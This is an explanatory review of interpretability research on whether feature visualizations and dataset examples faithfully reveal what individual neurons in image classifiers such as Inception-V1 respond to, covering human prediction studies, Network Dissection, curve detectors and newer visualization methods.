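# Do feature visualizations and maximally activating examples faithfully show what neurons represent?

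## How do researchers work out what a neuron represents?

Researchers use feature visualizations and maximally activating examples to judge what a single neuron in an artificial neural network represents. A feature visualization is an image that an optimization procedure builds from scratch to make the neuron respond strongly. Maximally activating examples are the real images in a dataset (or the real texts, for a language model) to which the neuron responds most strongly. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces this approach to neuroscience in the 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat, recorded from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular angle.

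Most of the work on image networks concerns Inception-V1 (also known as GoogLeNet), a 2014 network that sorts photographs into the categories of the ImageNet dataset. Each of its layers computes numbers from the layer before. A neuron, or unit, is a component that outputs a single number, called its activation, for each input. In image networks, "unit" usually means a channel, which is one small filter that the network applies at every position in the image. This gives a map of activations that researchers then average. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" more broadly for any function that turns the input into a single number, including a weighted mixture of neurons. Researchers name channels by layer and number, so "mixed4a, 143" (or 4a:143) is channel 143 of the layer mixed4a.

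A picture is faithful if what it suggests about a unit is true of the unit's behaviour on ordinary inputs. That can mean at least four things:

- Top inputs: the picture shows which inputs activate the unit most.
- Cause: it shows what in those inputs produces the activation. If a unit's strongest photographs all show a bird on a branch, either the bird or the branch could be responsible.
- Range: it shows how the unit behaves at every level of activation, including the weak levels that make up most of its activity.
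- Processing: the network arrives at the unit's activation for the picture by the same internal steps as for a photograph.

Maximally activating examples from a dataset are ordinary inputs, so the network processes them as it normally would. They also show which inputs in that dataset activate the neuron most strongly, but they are weak evidence of what in those inputs causes the activation. Feature visualization is largely meant to address this weakness, but the network may process the synthetic inputs it generates differently from ordinary ones.

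### Synthesizing a picture

The idea of optimizing an image for a unit dates from 2009, under the name activation maximization. Later arguments mostly concern the version that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, worked out for Inception-V1. The procedure begins with an objective, usually the activation of one channel over the whole image. It starts from an image x of random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would change the activation a(x), and moves every pixel in the direction that raises it:

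x ← x + ε · ∂a(x)/∂x

Here ε is a small step size. The method uses the same calculus as training a network, but it changes the image instead of the weights.

Without further constraints, this method produces an image full of fine, nonsensical patterns that strongly activate the unit, even when the step size is carefully tuned. Researchers only partly understand why. Inception-V1, like most such networks, has layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, and each of these layers adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient. The nonsensical patterns also seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer.

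The remedy is regularization, which means adding constraints that keep the image from turning into noise. The simplest form maximizes a(x) − R(x), where R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images. Penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels suppresses noise, but also legitimate sharp edges. At the strong extreme, a generator network trained on photographs produces very realistic pictures, but nobody can be sure whether a detail came from the unit or from the generator. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used two relatively weak forms of regularization.

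The Fourier parameterization adjusts the waves of different frequencies that add up to the image, instead of adjusting pixels, and rescales the frequencies so that all carry equal energy. It treats colour similarly, using correlations between colours that the researchers measured in the training set. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to resemble each other, so wave coefficients are better suited than pixels to being adjusted independently. This changes the path of the gradient ascent without moving the peaks. The inventors could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also steers it towards smoother peaks.

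The procedure also moves the image randomly before each of 2,560 steps. It pads the image, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. This favors patterns such as eyes and curves, which still activate the neuron after small movements, over patterns that work only at one exact alignment.

Both devices build in assumptions about what images should look like, and such assumptions still draw criticism. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses a later version of the Fourier method that fixes the strength of every wave and optimizes only its phase, to keep the image close to natural ones. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed constraints of this kind may introduce their own biases.

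There is also the matter of getting only one picture. Running the procedure again does not help much, because runs from different random starts often converge on similar images, as Nguyen and colleagues report. The 2017 article therefore optimizes several images together and rewards them for differing. For each image it computes a Gram matrix, a table whose entry for channels i and j is the product of their activations, summed over all positions:

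G(i, j) = Σ a(position, i) · a(position, j)

An image's Gram matrix records which channels of a layer are active together, which roughly captures the image's style. The diversity term is the negative cosine similarity between the Gram matrices, summed over all pairs of images, and the procedure maximizes it along with the activation.

The plain visualization of unit mixed4a, 143 has two eyes and only downward-curving edges, so a reader would reasonably conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some of the images have no eyes and one has upward-curving edges, but they all show fur. The photographs that activate the unit most strongly roughly support the fur description, and they include a spoon whose colour and texture are close to those of dog fur. The first picture did contain things that activate the unit, but it suggested the wrong description, which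 the additional pictures and the photographs corrected. However, the researchers made this check by eye on a unit they had picked as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often such corrections succeed.

### Causes and correlates

Searching a dataset is simpler than optimizing an image, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue that optimization separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. In photographs, things like birds and branches often appear together. The optimizer starts from noise, which contains neither, and adds what raises the activation.

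In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described unit 4b:409, which activates on photographs of dogs' heads. Judging from the photographs alone, the unit could be detecting snouts, or some fur texture found only on heads. Its visualization contained a snout, eyes and fur arranged as they are on a head, which makes it more likely that the unit detects dogs' heads.

This argument about cause is good but easy to overstate. Some of what appears in the image comes from regularization rather than from what the unit responds to, and the 2017 article acknowledges that the diversity term can add unrelated details, such as eyes. The features that maximize the activation in a synthetic image also may not be the ones that drive it in photographs.

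The inventors also had reservations. Genuine examples can mislead by showing only one facet of what a unit responds to, and optimization usually yields one extremely positive example, while a dataset offers the whole spectrum of activations. They wrote that feature visualization by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), the announcement that accompanied the article, made the bolder claim that the method could show what every neuron in the network detects, with edges building into textures, textures into patterns, and patterns into parts of objects.

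Unit mixed4e, 55 is an exception. With the diversity term, its visualizations show cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) later described it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and denied that these had anything subtle in common. They called neurons that respond strongly to several unrelated things polysemantic, and suspected that the network represented more features than it had neurons (the superposition hypothesis). Polysemantic neurons make a network's wiring much harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

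Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, draws a more skeptical conclusion from the same unit. He questions whether there is any meaning behind the pictures, because they vary greatly with the starting image and the settings. His criticism seems a little unfair in this case, since the pictures were made with a term meant to force variety. Still, someone who saw only one of them would have mislabeled the unit.

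### Network Dissection

If one unit can respond to both cats and cars, single units may be the wrong thing to examine. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had given reason for this doubt in 2013, before the pictures of 4e:55 were made, when they reported that random mixtures of units seemed just as meaningful as the units themselves. If so, we would learn no more about how computation is divided within the network from a picture of one unit than from a picture of a random mixture.

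Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, put this to a numerical test some months before the Google article appeared. They complained that visualizations reduce a network to images "which themselves must be interpreted", and they wanted to take the human reader out. Their method needs a dataset in which people have marked where each concept appears, in most cases pixel by pixel. They assembled one called Broden and scored each unit against 1,197 concepts:

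1. Record the unit's activation map for every image, and find the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and keep the region M above the threshold.
3. Compare M with the region L that people labelled with a concept, using intersection over union, IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|, with both counts summed over the dataset.
4. If the IoU exceeds 0.04, count the unit as a detector for that concept. If several concepts pass, keep the best.

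They then took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older classifier that they had trained to recognize places, and rotated the layer's activations at random. Each new "unit" was a random mixture of the old ones. The rotation loses no information, since a later layer could undo it. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. By this measure at least, single units are easier to interpret than random directions. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had the milder impression, from their own pictures, that random directions often looked interpretable, but less often than units did.

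To test the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted the automatic label for 37% in AlexNet's first layer and 71% in its fifth. They accepted human-written labels for 82% and 91% in the same layers.

That check covers only the unit's top inputs, and so does the method, because of the 0.5% threshold. Keeping only the best label also hides polysemantic neurons. For example, 4e:55 could be labelled a cat detector or a car detector, but not both. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching an understandable concept scores badly if the concept is missing from Broden's fixed list. The list covers scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, but not shapes such as a curve at one orientation,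 so some of the best-understood units in Inception-V1 would probably have failed the test or received a misleading name. In one AlexNet layer, a unit that people described as "horizontal lines" got the label "crosswalk".

Later versions relax these restrictions. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let the user name any concept, use a segmentation model to mark where it appears, and allow logical combinations such as "(cat and white) or dog". They also label five ranges of activation separately. For 512 units of a scene classifier, the overlap with the best combination of human-labelled concepts averaged 0.22 in the lowest range and 0.07 in the highest. Strong activations cover less area, which by itself tends to shrink the overlap, but these results give little reason to think that a unit fits a human concept best at its peak. Some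 units may not fit any short label. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which labels units without marked regions, warns that some may perform different functions at different activation ranges.

Freiesleben finds the original scores unimpressive. Even the best examples in the paper overlap their concept by only about 30%, the cut-off of 0.04 is unexplained, and up to 37 units of one network share the label "airplane". The low overlap is partly an artefact of the measure. If M covers 0.5% of the positions and a concept covers 5%, the IoU cannot exceed about a tenth, even when every active position lies inside the concept. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off did not affect the ranking of networks.

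His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a unit represents a concept only if it activates along with the concept and removing it damages the network's handling of that concept. A follow-up study in 2018 removed units, and by his reading the affected classes lost about 8% of their performance on average and 50% in one extreme case. Overlap scores and synthesized images don't show what removing a unit would do.

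### The curve detectors

By 2020, many researchers took it for granted that meaningful neurons exist, while others held that the apparent examples were mistakes, or that image networks respond mostly to texture. Olah and colleagues, by then at OpenAI, responded by studying a small group of neurons with every method they could think of. The group was a family of ten units in the layer mixed3b of Inception-V1, and they report that each unit responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at its own orientation. Curves suited this work because they are only slightly more complex than edges, which nearly everyone agrees that networks detect, and because they are easy to draw.

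Visualizations of the units studied in *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) always come out as curves, even when a diversity term is added to encourage other images. But Cammarata, Goh and colleagues questioned whether such "superstimuli" represent a unit's ordinary behaviour, since it could behave quite differently at weaker activations. To check this for one unit, 3b:379, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images, drawn from all levels of activation, without seeing their activations. The categories were curves, imperfect curves, curves of an opposing orientation and images without a curve. The groups separated cleanly by activation, with curves activating the unit most strongly.

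The rest of that analysis is less clear-cut. The unit activates in just 11% of cases, and mostly weakly. Most of the images that Cammarata classed as curves fell where the unit was weakly active or silent, which the paper attributes partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. When each level of activation is weighted by its contribution to the unit's average output, curves and imperfect curves account for 55%. For some images that he had not marked as curves, the researchers visualized which earlier units had driven the activation, saw faint curves, and concluded that the unit had detected curves more accurately than he had. They may be right, but they used one kind of feature visualization to settle a doubt about what another kind shows. The same technique did help with clocks, a correlate of curves that appears in many of the photographs that activate the unit most strongly.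 The visualizations showed that curves had caused the activation.

Other tests don't require interpreting images. When the researchers rotated photographs, one unit's activation fell as that of the next unit in the family rose. They also drew curves by computer, varying radius and orientation, and the best drawings raised activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Angles made of two straight lines worked less well, but the response grew as the corner became rounder. Colour and fill made little difference. One weakness was that barely perceptible changes to the drawings could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The family also has no unit for some orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) later found several of the missing detectors as combinations of neurons, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites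 a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

Researchers also examine the weights between neurons. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each earlier, cruder curve detector to a later one. When the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights follow the shape of the curve, so the later detector adds up evidence for a short tangent piece at every point. Negative weights connect detectors with opposing orientations. In the next layers, units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take the curve detectors as input. Many smaller weights remain unexplained.

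Finally, the researchers wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of replacement neurons over five layers, without training, based on what they believed the algorithm to be. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues compared these artificial neurons with the natural ones on drawn curves, and the responses roughly matched across a range of radii and orientations.

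Most of the case for curve detectors does not rest on synthesized pictures, but it still depends on them indirectly. Researchers can interpret a weight only if they already know what the units at both ends respond to, and Olah describes using visualizations as "variable names" for neurons. The handwritten network is the best evidence that researchers did not badly misread the weights, because a bad misreading should have produced units that did not respond to curves. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons might still respond to some rare second stimulus.

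The critics' complaint applied to pictures of single units in general, not only to those of curve detectors. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, list three assumptions that such pictures encourage: that the picture is representative of the unit's behaviour, that the unit is responsible for a clearly defined part of the task, and that its behaviour is representative of the network's. The circuits researchers had some evidence on the second assumption. When they removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, for instance, the network misclassified animals facing right.

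Cammarata and colleagues could not repeat the whole exercise for every neuron. They had expected to understand the curve family in a week, and it took months. Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of Inception-V1's 10,000 neurons quite well. Cammarata and colleagues thought this limit mattered less than it might seem, because a visualization and some dataset examples had shown them the basics of the curve units at first glance. That first impression was right for curves, but it was the main evidence for most other units. The curve work does not measure how often it would be right for those units, or whether people outside the team could use the same pictures to predict what a unit will do.

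## Do the pictures help people predict what a neuron will do?

If a picture shows what a unit responds to, someone who has studied the picture should be able to guess which of two new photographs will activate the unit more. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They knew of earlier studies in which people predicted a network's final answer, but none in which people predicted how the units inside it would respond.

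### Choosing between two photographs

Each trial concerns one unit of Inception-V1. The participant sees nine reference images on one side of the screen that activate the unit very strongly, and nine on the other side that activate it very weakly. Two ordinary photographs appear between them, one from each extreme of the unit's activations across 50,000 ImageNet images. The participant clicks the photograph they expect to activate the unit strongly, then learns the right answer. Random guessing would be right half the time.

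Depending on the block of trials, participants see synthetic reference images made with the 2017 recipe, reference photographs, or no references. Ten people who knew about image networks judged 45 units. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, and were close to chance without references. With photographs they were also more confident, and their correct answers came 3.7 seconds sooner on average. The researchers had intended the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that people did better with them.

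So the synthetic images carry some information about the unit, but less than photographs found by searching the dataset. A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 units, varied how many reference images people saw. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. With the full set of 18, it was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. The group later repeated the comparison online with 260 people and a subset of the units, and got 65% for synthetic images and 84% for photographs. The score for photographs held up fairly well across these runs, while the original 82% for synthetic images looks like the high end of the range.

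Thirteen of the 23 participants had no background in the field, and they did about as well as the experts. Nine of the 45 units in the first experiment had been hand-picked as especially interpretable, and people did only slightly better on them. The difference was not significant for either kind of reference image alone, but it was when the two kinds were pooled (p = 0.035). With ten participants this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that researchers had been publishing wildly unrepresentative pictures.

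Borowski and colleagues tested participants on photographs, which may give photographs an unfair advantage over synthetic images as references. They defend this choice on the grounds that people want explanations of how units behave on natural inputs, and that if synthetic images capture more precisely what a unit is sensitive to, that precision should help here too. This seems right for prediction, but the test doesn't establish which feature causes a unit to activate. If a bird detector's strongest photographs all show branches too, a participant who mistakes it for a branch detector will still choose correctly, because the correct test photograph is also among those that activate the unit most strongly. Some participants also worked by elimination, recognizing the weakly activating photograph and choosing the other one. The researchers say they were often surprised when people got a trial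 right, and that they don't know how people did it.

The synthetic reference images also activated their units about ten times as strongly as the reference photographs did. The researchers tried to even this out by stopping the optimization once an image matched the photographs' activation, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly any meaningful features. In these examples, then, recognizable content appeared only at activations far above those of the strongest photographs.

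The averages hide some large differences between units. For one unit in the layer mixed4d, four of ten participants were right with synthetic images, but nine were right with photographs. For one unit in mixed5b, it was the other way round.

### Covering part of a photograph

After reviewers and audiences raised the question of cause, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a second task, described in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They reasoned that someone who knows what causes an activation can predict how it will change when part of the image is covered. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered in a uniform colour. In one copy, they placed the square where it lowers the activation most, and in the other, where it leaves the activation highest.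 Participants had to pick the copy that activates the unit more.

They tested 18 units of Inception-V1 with 50 online participants in each of five conditions:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 68% (67% in the paper's results section) |
| Photographs, photographs mixed with synthetic images, or blurred photographs | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60% |

Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. Two common-sense rules that ignore the unit reached 63%: choose the copy whose main object is less covered, or the copy whose square hides the plainer region. People shown synthetic images scored about five points higher than these rules. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the low scores, since the two first authors did all the trials themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher.

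The most informative condition used photographs in which the researchers blurred everything except the patch that mattered most to the unit. This comes close to showing people what activates the unit. If even these photographs did not help people more than ordinary ones, part of the difficulty probably lies in the task.

A fixed square can test whether people know roughly which part of an image activates a unit. It doesn't seem to disrupt the network much otherwise. The network's top five guesses with and without the square agreed for 97.8% of the images. But the square's side is 40% of the image's, so it will often cover both a dog's eye and most of its head. The test then can't distinguish a unit for eyes from a unit for heads, as Olah and colleagues had claimed synthetic images could. It also works badly for textures. If fur fills the photograph, a square in either position hides about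 the same amount of it, so the two copies activate the unit almost equally. People did tend to be more accurate when the copies differed more. Covering part of an image also tests only what happens when a feature is removed, whereas the drawn curves in the earlier work tested what happens when one is added.

Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the square's fixed size and shape limit how precisely it can cover the cause. Their result is good evidence against a large causal advantage for synthetic images, but the task could miss a smaller advantage in telling apart features that lie close together.

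### Other networks and weaker activations

Newer, larger networks than Inception-V1 might have units that are easier to interpret, because they have more units to spread their features over and so may rely less on superposition. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by repeating the choice between two photographs on nine networks, from Inception-V1 with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed all their quality checks.

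Scaling up models or training data did not help people predict what neurons would do. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on every network, and slightly lower on the newest designs than on Inception-V1. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million made no clear difference to the average score. People scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images on every network tested with both. This was true even for a network trained to resist adversarial examples, although synthetic images worked better for that network than for its ordinary version.

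The more important result came from a harder version of the task. The two test photographs had previously come from the very extremes of a unit's activations. For ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on the larger dataset, the researchers kept the same reference images but drew test photographs from less extreme levels, starting with the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell close to chance when they were synthetic images. The researchers tested the 95th and 85th percentiles only with photographs as references.

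An image at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99 out of 100 images do, so the activation is still strong. If people cannot recognize such an image after studying the synthetic ones, they have learned about only a very small part of the unit's range. A high score on the easy task does not guarantee that someone understands the unit in general, because units that people found easy at the extremes were not reliably easy at lower activations.

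Some of the drop was inevitable, because two photographs with more similar activations are harder to tell apart even for someone who understands the unit well. Zimmermann and colleagues also considered whether the harder test was unfair. If a unit's highest activations formed a separate cluster, the reference images might show one behaviour and the test photographs another. They found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, and concluded that both kinds of image probably reflect the same behaviour. A single peak does not rule out two behaviours, since a unit could respond most strongly to cats and somewhat less strongly to cars without any gap between them. Even then, the synthetic images would have failed to show the unit's range, because they would have missed the cars.

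Perhaps the poor scores reflect an outdated recipe, and better pictures would help people more. Researchers had tuned the 2017 recipe on Inception-V1, and this study adjusted only the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network. It had no synthetic images for the two vision transformers (a newer type of network), because no method for making them was generally accepted.

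### More natural pictures

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, had a specific diagnosis. When they applied the 2017 method to a vision transformer, the images contained far more fine detail (high frequencies) than photographs do. They did not see this in older networks. Their method, MACO, keeps the waves of the 2017 method but fixes the magnitude (strength) of each at the average for ImageNet photographs, and optimizes only the phases (where the crests fall):

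φ* = argmax over φ of E[ a( τ( F⁻¹( r · e^(iφ) ) ) ) ]

r contains the fixed magnitudes, φ contains the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. τ is a random crop with some added noise, a is the activation, and E averages over the random crops and noise. People recognize objects mainly by phase, so fixing the magnitudes lets the optimizer change what matters most to a viewer while preventing it from adding too much fine detail.

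The researchers tested MACO with the covered-square task. In a pilot with 42 people, participants who saw no reference images were right 83% of the time, because one of the squares often landed on the background. For the main study, they moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object. The 2021 design positioned the square by the same rule as the pilot, so it may have had the same problem.

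The main study had 174 participants and three networks. With MACO images, the odds of a correct answer were 2.0 to 2.5 times the odds without images, depending on whether a mask hid the parts that the optimization had barely changed. MACO also clearly beat the 2017 method, which did not differ significantly from showing no images.

This is a real improvement in a test of prediction, but the test covered only units in the output layer, where each unit stands for a known class such as broccoli or peacock. A participant who recognizes broccoli in the picture can choose the copy in which the broccoli is still visible. The study doesn't show whether MACO helps with inner units, whose meaning is unknown. It also had no condition with photographs, so it can't show whether MACO closes the gap that Borowski and colleagues found.

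Fel and colleagues also removed parts of each method one after another and measured how natural the resulting images looked and how strongly they activated the unit. The middle column below gives an image's distance from real images of its class, measured inside the network, so a lower number means a more natural image.

| Method | Distance from real images | Activation of the output unit |
|---|---|---|
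| MACO | 572 | 5.12 |
| MACO without mask | 618 | 5.05 |
| MACO without mask or crops | 680 | 8.18 |
| MACO without mask, crops or noise | 707 | 11.7 |
| 2017 method | 673 | 3.22 |
| 2017 method without random transformations | 736 | 12.4 |

Within each method, removing the random transformations made the images less natural but increased how much they activated the unit. The researchers call this an inherent trade-off, but it does not hold between the methods, since complete MACO produced images that were both more natural and more activating than the complete 2017 method did. The researchers also point out that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation. If a network relies on a spurious feature, a picture may have to look unnatural to show it.

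*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a synthetic image to match the activations of about 50 real reference images, instead of maximizing a unit's activation. The reference images are random members of a class for an output unit, and the most strongly activating patches of photographs for an inner one. For each channel in several layers, the method sorts the activations from the synthetic image and those from the reference images, then adjusts the synthetic image until the two sorted lists match. An image that repeats one eye forty times wouldn't match, because real images don't produce so many high activations in the same channel. For inner units, the method also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit, which is meant to keep out irrelevant background.

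In VITAL's main user study, 58 people rated how well a picture fitted a word, rated how well it matched the image patches that most strongly activated a unit, and described pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks, but they measure whether people can recognize what is in a picture, not whether they can predict what a unit will do. The second task also favours VITAL because VITAL builds its pictures to resemble such patches.

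A smaller study with 42 people did test prediction, using the covered-square task. On nine inner units of ResNet-50, participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the 2017 method. If there were 126 answers per method, which would fit these percentages, VITAL led MACO by eight answers. Görgün and colleagues report no condition with photographs and none without pictures. The lack of a condition without pictures is a serious omission because the 2017 method scored about 20 points higher here than in the 2021 study, and the trials may have been easy, as they were in MACO's pilot.

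VITAL's results complicate the trade-off between natural appearance and activation. The researchers compared synthetic images for 90 inner units of ResNet-50 with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. VITAL's images activated the unit more than the photographs did in about 56% of comparisons, against 31% for the 2017 method and 26% for MACO, even though those two methods maximize activation and VITAL does not. In Inception-V1, synthetic images had produced much higher activations than the photographs. The settings may explain part of the difference, but on some newer networks the older methods seem to produce images that neither look natural nor activate units especially strongly.

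*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) treats the trade-off as a problem in probability. Let p be the distribution of natural images and a(x) the activation for image x. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level, the paper looks for the one closest to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution is

q(x) = p(x) · e^(β·a(x)) / Z

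where Z makes the probabilities add up to one and β depends on the chosen level. Raising an image's activation by one multiplies its relative probability by e^β. Small values of β give ordinary images and large values give strongly activating ones. The method draws samples from q with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and the researchers apply it to learned features of the vision model DINOv3.

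The paper compares this theoretically with a dataset search. If the search keeps only images above an activation threshold, the selection depends heavily on the threshold chosen, and for the same average activation it is at least as far from natural images as q is. In a two-dimensional toy example, the distance from p was 0.62 with a threshold and 0.51 with q. The paper calls an explanation faithful when its images activate the feature strongly, and interpretable when they stay close to natural images. An explanation could do well on both and still leave people unable to predict how the feature will respond to a new photograph.

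Making pictures more natural in this way also weakens the original argument for synthetic images, which is that they separate causes from correlates. The formula for q only reweights natural images, so its samples will usually contain whatever tends to accompany the cause in photographs. VITAL's images can also contain such correlates, taken from its reference images, except where its weighting removes them. The closer synthetic images come to natural ones, the more these methods need a direct comparison with photographs in a test of prediction.

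## Can a visualization misrepresent how the network handles real images?

Tests of prediction measure what people learn from a picture, not whether the network processes the synthetic image in the same way as a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examine that second question in *Don't trust your eyes*. They call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images.

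By that definition the 2017 method is unreliable, because the researchers altered Inception-V1 so that its visualizations showed arbitrary pictures while its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. This matters to an auditor inspecting a network whose trainer may want to disguise it. It is weak evidence about unaltered networks, because the researchers built the mismatch on purpose and ordinary training isn't designed to produce one. They present the result as a proof of concept, and it led them to look for a similar mismatch in a network that nobody had tampered with.

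### Comparing activations layer by layer

Photographs of airplanes share features such as wings, so they should activate some of the same units in the layers before the output. A good visualization of the output unit for "airplane" should activate those units too. Geirhos and colleagues chose output units for their check because we know what each one is supposed to detect.

They picked ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten visualizations of each with the 2017 method. They ran these images and ordinary photographs through Inception-V1, leaving out photographs that the network misclassified. To compare two images, they took the activations in one layer and calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two lists rank the same items. They then put the average for each layer on a common scale:

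normalized similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_vis compares a visualization with photographs of its class, s_same compares photographs of the same class, and s_diff compares photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means the visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

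The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and then rose. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. So for most of the network, a visualization of "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The researchers accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in low-level features, but they expected more similarity in the middle layers, where units supposedly respond to parts of objects. They concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

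That conclusion is broader than the evidence. The check covered only output units, and a visualization of a unit in an early or middle layer passes through fewer layers before reaching it. Curve detectors, for example, are well before the output, and tests with photographs and drawings support what their visualizations suggest.

A visualization can also score badly even if it shows the right object. The correlation covers every channel at every position, or 802,816 values in the largest layer. If a visualization has dogs' faces scattered across it, its activations will not match those from a photograph of one dog in the middle, even if the same channels are active. The correlation also counts activations that contribute nothing to the class's output, such as those caused by the background. It therefore measures how similarly a whole layer responds to two images, which is only indirect evidence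 about the steps that lead to one unit's activation. A comparison that weighted each activation by its contribution to that unit would be more convincing.

A reviewer asked whether the visualizations failed only because they were unlike the network's training images. The researchers recalculated the two baselines with ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes, and NINCO, which has photographs of objects outside those classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class from either set were still much more similar to each other than the visualizations were to ImageNet photographs. Unfamiliar objects alone therefore don't explain the result. But both sets contain only photographs, and the researchers acknowledge that synthetic images may be much further from the training data than NINCO is.

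*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a statistical reason to expect some mismatch. Optimization looks for the peak of a distribution, while photographs are more like samples, and in high dimensions the peak can be very different from a typical sample. For example, if someone draws sets of 10,000 independent values from a standard normal distribution, the most probable set is all zeros, but nearly every set drawn lies about 100 away from that point.

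### Newer methods

Geirhos and colleagues recommend running their check on every new visualization method. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) does so for a method that starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise. Leaving out the random transformations, it maximizes

a(x) − λ · ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where a(x) is the unit's activation, h(x) contains the activations in a chosen layer, and λ controls how closely they must match the photograph's. Conventional visualizations failed the check again. The new images passed, and on average they were even closer to photographs of the class than those photographs were to each other.

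This result is partly by design, because the method penalizes images whose activations depart from a photograph's. A picture that passes the test can also still be a poor explanation. When the researchers started from a photograph of an iguana and used the method to increase the activation of the "school bus" unit, the image changed substantially. A viewer could wrongly conclude that the network had found something like a school bus in the original photograph. The researchers therefore add a map showing which parts of the original photograph activated the unit.

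Geirhos and colleagues give a similar warning about their own check. Suppose all the cows in the training data stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check, but it would not show that the cow has no effect on the unit.

For VITAL, which matches the activations of real images, Görgün and colleagues took a simpler measurement. They made visualizations of a network's output units and checked whether the network assigned each one to the intended class. They also gave the pictures to CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text:

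| Method | Correct class according to ResNet-50 | Correct class according to CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 21% | 7% |
| MACO | 29% | 13% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 30% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% |

The low scores for the 2017 method and MACO are surprising because both maximize the output unit for the intended class. Their images evidently activate other output units even more. The problem is worse in some networks than in others, with the 2017 method scoring 16% on DenseNet121 and 60% on ConvNeXt.

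VITAL's score on ResNet-50 is weaker evidence than its score on CLIP, because the method copies activations from photographs of the class and did not optimize its images for CLIP. DeepInversion, an older method that also uses statistics of the network's activations, shows why it is useful to test images on a second model. ResNet-50 classified all of DeepInversion's images correctly, but CLIP, which scored 69% on real photographs, recognized fewer than a third.

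*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* acknowledges that favouring natural images may hide unnatural-looking evidence that the model uses. Leaving it out could even help a method pass the layer-by-layer check.

### What the extremes of a function reveal

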